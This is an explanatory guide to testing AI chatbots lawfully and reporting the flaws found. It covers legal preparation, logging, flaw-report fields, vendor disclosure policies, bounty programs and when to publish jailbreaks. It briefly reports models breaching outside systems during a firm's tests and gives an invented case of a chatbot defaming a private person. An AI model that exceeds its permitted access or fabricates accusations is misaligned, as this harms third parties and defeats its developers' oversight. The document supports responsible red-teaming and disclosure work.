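Someone without safe harbor protection can still test a model lawfully, but they have to do most of the legal work before they send their first message, because reporting a weakness afterwards does not undo a breach of the terms or a crime.

### Before the test

1. Save dated copies of the terms of use and usage policy of every company whose service the test will touch.
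2. Look for a program or safe harbor that covers both the product and the kind of harm. Rules written for security flaws may not protect someone who is testing for libel.
3. If nothing applies, ask for written permission. The request should name the accounts, the model, the dates, the kind of output sought and the right to publish the results.
4. Write down the scope of the test and a rule for when it stops.

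A company that doesn't answer has not given permission. The tester can then switch to an open-weight model whose license allows the test, look for a university that has access, or drop the project. If she plans to breach the terms anyway, she should at least get legal advice first.

The stopping rule might be 40 conversations, or fewer if the model produces something illegal or dangerous in itself. Choosing the number in advance also keeps the result honest. Suppose a safeguard fails in a share *p* of conversations, and a tester stops at her first success, after *N* conversations, and reports a failure rate of 1/*N*. On average she will report

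*p* × ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*).

If the true rate is 5%, this comes to about 16%, because lucky early successes produce very high figures.

### During the test

The tester should use her own account and invented people, keep the output to herself, and stay away from other customers' data. Anthropic asks people who look for security flaws to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. Measuring a model's failure rate rarely takes hundreds of harmful outputs.

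A tester's log should record the time, model version, settings, exact messages and result of every attempt, including the failures. She usually needs to keep only a few examples of the harmful text and a score for each of the others, but if she expects a lawsuit, deleting anything could look like destroying evidence.

Images that may be child sexual abuse material need different treatment, because even attaching one to a report can be a crime. The tester should stop, make no copies and get legal advice on reporting it. The company's reporting form may not explain this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only one gave guidance on such material.

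### What goes into a flaw report

The most detailed proposal for handling the results is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find a flaw report it to nobody, or to only one of the developers it affects. The paper proposes a standard report that includes the system tested, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags for prioritizing it. If the flaw is harmful output, the report should also include how often that output appears.

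In the invented case, the researcher got the false accusation after a dozen messages. Suppose she then ran the test in 40 new conversations about an invented person, and it worked in nine. Her report could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name and email address, not for publication |
| System | ExampleChat 4, public website, default settings, used from the United Kingdom |
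| Time | 2 to 4 November 2026 |
| Flaw | After refusing at first, the model accused a private person of theft and made up a newspaper quotation |
| Frequency | 9 of 40 new conversations (95% confidence interval: 12% to 38%) |
| How to reproduce it | Full logs in the encrypted attachment, including the 31 failures; a real name in the first test has been replaced with "Person A" |
| Policy violated | Ban on creating deceptive information about a person |
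| Tags | Defamation; harms third parties; open to deliberate misuse; no known victim; no illegal images |
| Other systems | Not tested |
| Publication | Nothing so far; plans to publish the failure rate, without the messages, on 1 February 2027 |

Triage means sorting reports by urgency. The tags let a company's staff deal first with flaws that have already hurt someone, and send libel and malware to different teams. FLARE-AI, an open-source form that Longpre and Zhu's group built after the 2025 paper, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question blocks the normal submission and brings up guidance on where to report the material.

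The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, because reporters wanted it short and the people who receive reports wanted detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it. Most existing forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only two of the 12 systems record whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to fix first.

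### Flaws that several companies share

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, because developers train similar systems on similar data. If a tester reports it to only one developer, the others remain exposed, and a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected, including companies that build products on the model. The center would also set a publication date and handle requests to postpone it.

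A shared disclosure date matters as much as shared information. In late July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. No jailbreak was involved, but if one had been, the first announcement could have given abusers seven weeks to try it on a model that its developer had not yet fixed.

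A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be a target for theft. FLARE-AI avoids keeping one by letting reporters create reports on their own computers and choose who receives them. Nobody has yet measured whether the form gets flaws fixed faster.

### What 264 vendors accept

The largest study of company policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), first released as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They took 264 vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner and searched bounty platforms, standard security files on websites, and search engines for each vendor's disclosure policy. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently labeled a sample of 100 excerpts from these policies and agreed closely.

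| Group | Approach to AI flaws | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Explains which reports it accepts, or offers a separate channel | 46 | 17% |
| Silent | Accepts reports of flaws but does not mention AI | 115 | 44% |
| Restrictive | Has no reporting channel, or refuses reports about AI | 103 | 39% |

"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, because only seven of its members expressly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no channel for them, which at a young company may be neglect rather than policy.

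Vendors are most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine vendors that mention unauthorized access to data accept reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them. Piao and colleagues found reasons for refusing, including that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. The first reason does not account for the neighbor, who was harmed by a conversation he took no part in.

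Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents. Content-safety problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them. These figures exaggerate a real mismatch. Many of the 264 vendors sell data tools that rarely produce public scandals, and the 5% is about 13 vendors, or roughly 27% of the 48 whose policies mention AI. The incidents also come largely from news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot's false statements than a security flaw that a company fixed quietly.

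### Four companies' programs

None of the four companies below pays for ordinary jailbreaks through a public program. Microsoft's row describes the 2025 rules for its AI assistant, Copilot, so a tester should check whether they have changed.

| Company | Jailbreaks in the public program | Other route for jailbreaks | Top rewards | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions for some flaws | Private program on biological risks | $7,500 for public safety reports; $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak | Nondisclosure agreement in the private program |
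| Anthropic | Excluded | Email, or a private program | $35,000 in the private program | Nondisclosure agreement in the private program; publication of security flaws only after written confirmation |
| Google | Excluded | Feedback button in the product | $30,000 for other AI flaws | Coordinated disclosure |
| Microsoft | Excluded if the attack has no security impact on anyone but the attacker | Ordinary feedback | $30,000 for Copilot flaws | Coordinated disclosure |

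OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety program in March, mainly for reports of AI agents that attackers can hijack and of ways around account restrictions. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports the top reward. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology program permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, but applicants need the company's approval. OpenAI pays far more for security flaws, with up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

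Anthropic has run private contests for universal jailbreaks since 2024. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find on social media or forums, so they can report one without having tested anything. Other jailbreaks can be reported to a dedicated email address, but the public program's safe harbor covers "vulnerabilities", and its rules exclude jailbreaks from the program. A tester should therefore ask whether the safe harbor covers her before she starts.

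Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI bug bounty program it opened in October 2025 because it did not think a reward program was the right way to deal with content problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The program pays up to $30,000 including bonuses. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the top reward without bonuses.

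The researcher in the hypothetical case would probably earn nothing from any of them. OpenAI's exceptions cover flaws that lead directly to "user harm" and have a specific fix, but the neighbor is not a user.

Even people whose reports are in scope may earn little. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 critique, found that OpenAI's public safety program had rewarded only six reports and that recent rewards averaged $250. The number may be low because the products are robust, few people know of the program, or OpenAI rejects too many reports. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company doesn't publish what it rejects. The critique also objects to a requirement that an attack work at least half the time, but OpenAI's announcement applies that threshold only to hijacked agents.

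The reward may not justify signing a nondisclosure agreement that stops a tester from publishing or from warning other developers. She should check the agreement for an end date and an exception for reports to other affected companies. Anthropic promises in its public rules never to restrict a tester's freedom to report similar flaws to other organizations, so she can ask for the same promise in the private program.

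### Whether to publish

Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to thousands of people who could not have built it, but keeping it secret lets the developer delay fixing the safeguard, and users and regulators never learn how weak it was. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes both practices, with researchers emailing some flaws to a developer and never hearing of them again, and announcing others on social media to shame the company.

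Research on ordinary software supports the claim that disclosure creates pressure to fix flaws. A 2010 study cited by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. More recently, the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the five flaws the firm had identified publicly had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately did not. Publicity may explain the difference, but so may researchers' tendency to wait for a fix before they publish.

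Companies can reply that publicity may provoke an overreaction. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it knew of a way to jailbreak Claude Fable 5, and restricted foreigners' access to that model and to Mythos 5. *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* (Reed, 2026) reports that the company shut down both models for everyone because it had no other way to comply. Anthropic disagreed that the jailbreak justified this.

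Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after those affected have had time to act. Suppose 20 people a day find and use a jailbreak on their own, and 2,000 a day would use it if someone published the method. The developer would take 200 days to fix it without pressure, but only 10 days after publication. Keeping the method private until the fix would then lead to fewer uses, about 4,000 compared with 20,000 if it were published immediately.

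| What the tester does | Uses of the jailbreak before the fix |
|---|---|
| Reports privately and never publishes | 4,000 |
| Publishes the method at once | 20,000 |
| Sets a 60-day deadline, and the developer fixes the flaw on day 60 | 1,200 |
| Sets a 60-day deadline, the developer misses it, and she publishes the method | 21,200 |

With these numbers, a deadline does less harm than permanent silence only if developers miss it less than 14% of the time. The tester can reduce the harm from a missed deadline by still withholding the method. She can instead publish the model's name, the kind of harm, the failure rate and the date of her report, which are enough to embarrass the company without revealing the jailbreak. Other researchers can't check her result without the messages, so she can share those privately with a few who agree to keep them secret.

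Anthropic asks researchers who find security flaws not to disclose even that the flaws exist until it gives written confirmation, and its rules set no deadline for that confirmation. By contrast, Anthropic sets a deadline when it reports serious flaws in other organizations' software. That deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 in January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*.

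### Why a patch settles less for a model

In ordinary software, a developer can often stop an attack by correcting the faulty line of code. Updating a model may only make it less likely to give the harmful answer. If the researcher's nine successes in 40 fall to one in 40 after an update, the company has made progress, but neither side can say the flaw is gone. Slightly different wording might also bring the rate back up. OpenAI has argued that such weaknesses don't suit bounty programs because they are not separate faults that it can fix directly.

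If the researcher's test stops working, she may not know whether the company fixed the weakness. She should ask for the date of any fix and, if she still has permission, repeat the original test.

Publishing a software vulnerability alerts users, who often have to install the patch themselves. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, because the provider updates it for everyone, so the remaining reasons to publish a jailbreak are to hold the company to account and to help other developers and researchers. With an open-weight model, no waiting period will make the method safe to publish, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

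A deadline for fixing a jailbreak therefore needs a measurable goal. The tester and the company could agree that she will publish once the jailbreak works in fewer than 1% of attempts when her test is repeated, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Confirming a rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts in which the jailbreak never works, so the company is better placed to repeat the test and show her the results.

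### How a report changes responsibility

After the researcher's report, the developer can no longer say it didn't know about the weakness. If the man later uses the same weakness against his neighbor, the neighbor doesn't have to prove that a careful developer would have found it. The remaining question is whether the developer had enough time and a reasonable way to reduce the risk. It has a good defense if it received the report the day before, but probably not if it ignored the report for six months.

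The report has to be specific to have this effect. Developers already know that chatbots can be tricked into lying, so the tester should include a failure rate, logs and the model version. She should keep proof of when she sent the report and of any reply. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its public program within three business days. She should not attach conditions, because a demand for payment could look like extortion. OpenAI requires people who report security incidents to share the information unconditionally.

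When a company calls a report "out of scope", it decides only that it won't pay for it. Someone at the company has still read the report, or could have, and a court may treat the company as knowing its contents. Companies might respond by refusing to accept reports, but that is a poor defense in a negligence case, because a claimant can argue that a careful company would have given people a way to report problems.

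Notice matters less under rules that don't depend on what the company knew, such as the rule in *Cox* and Minnesota's suspended law on nudified images. A report to one developer also doesn't put the others on notice, but a shared reporting channel would give each of them a dated copy.

Reporting the weakness doesn't make the tester responsible for what others later do with it, as long as she keeps the method private. If she publishes working instructions before the weakness is fixed, an injured person could argue that she made a foreseeable wrong easier to commit.

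The neighbor may never learn that anyone warned the company. A nondisclosure agreement doesn't normally stop a court from ordering the company to produce the report, but the neighbor's lawyer has to know to ask for it. If the researcher has published the failure rate she found and the date she reported it, the lawyer can find both with a search.
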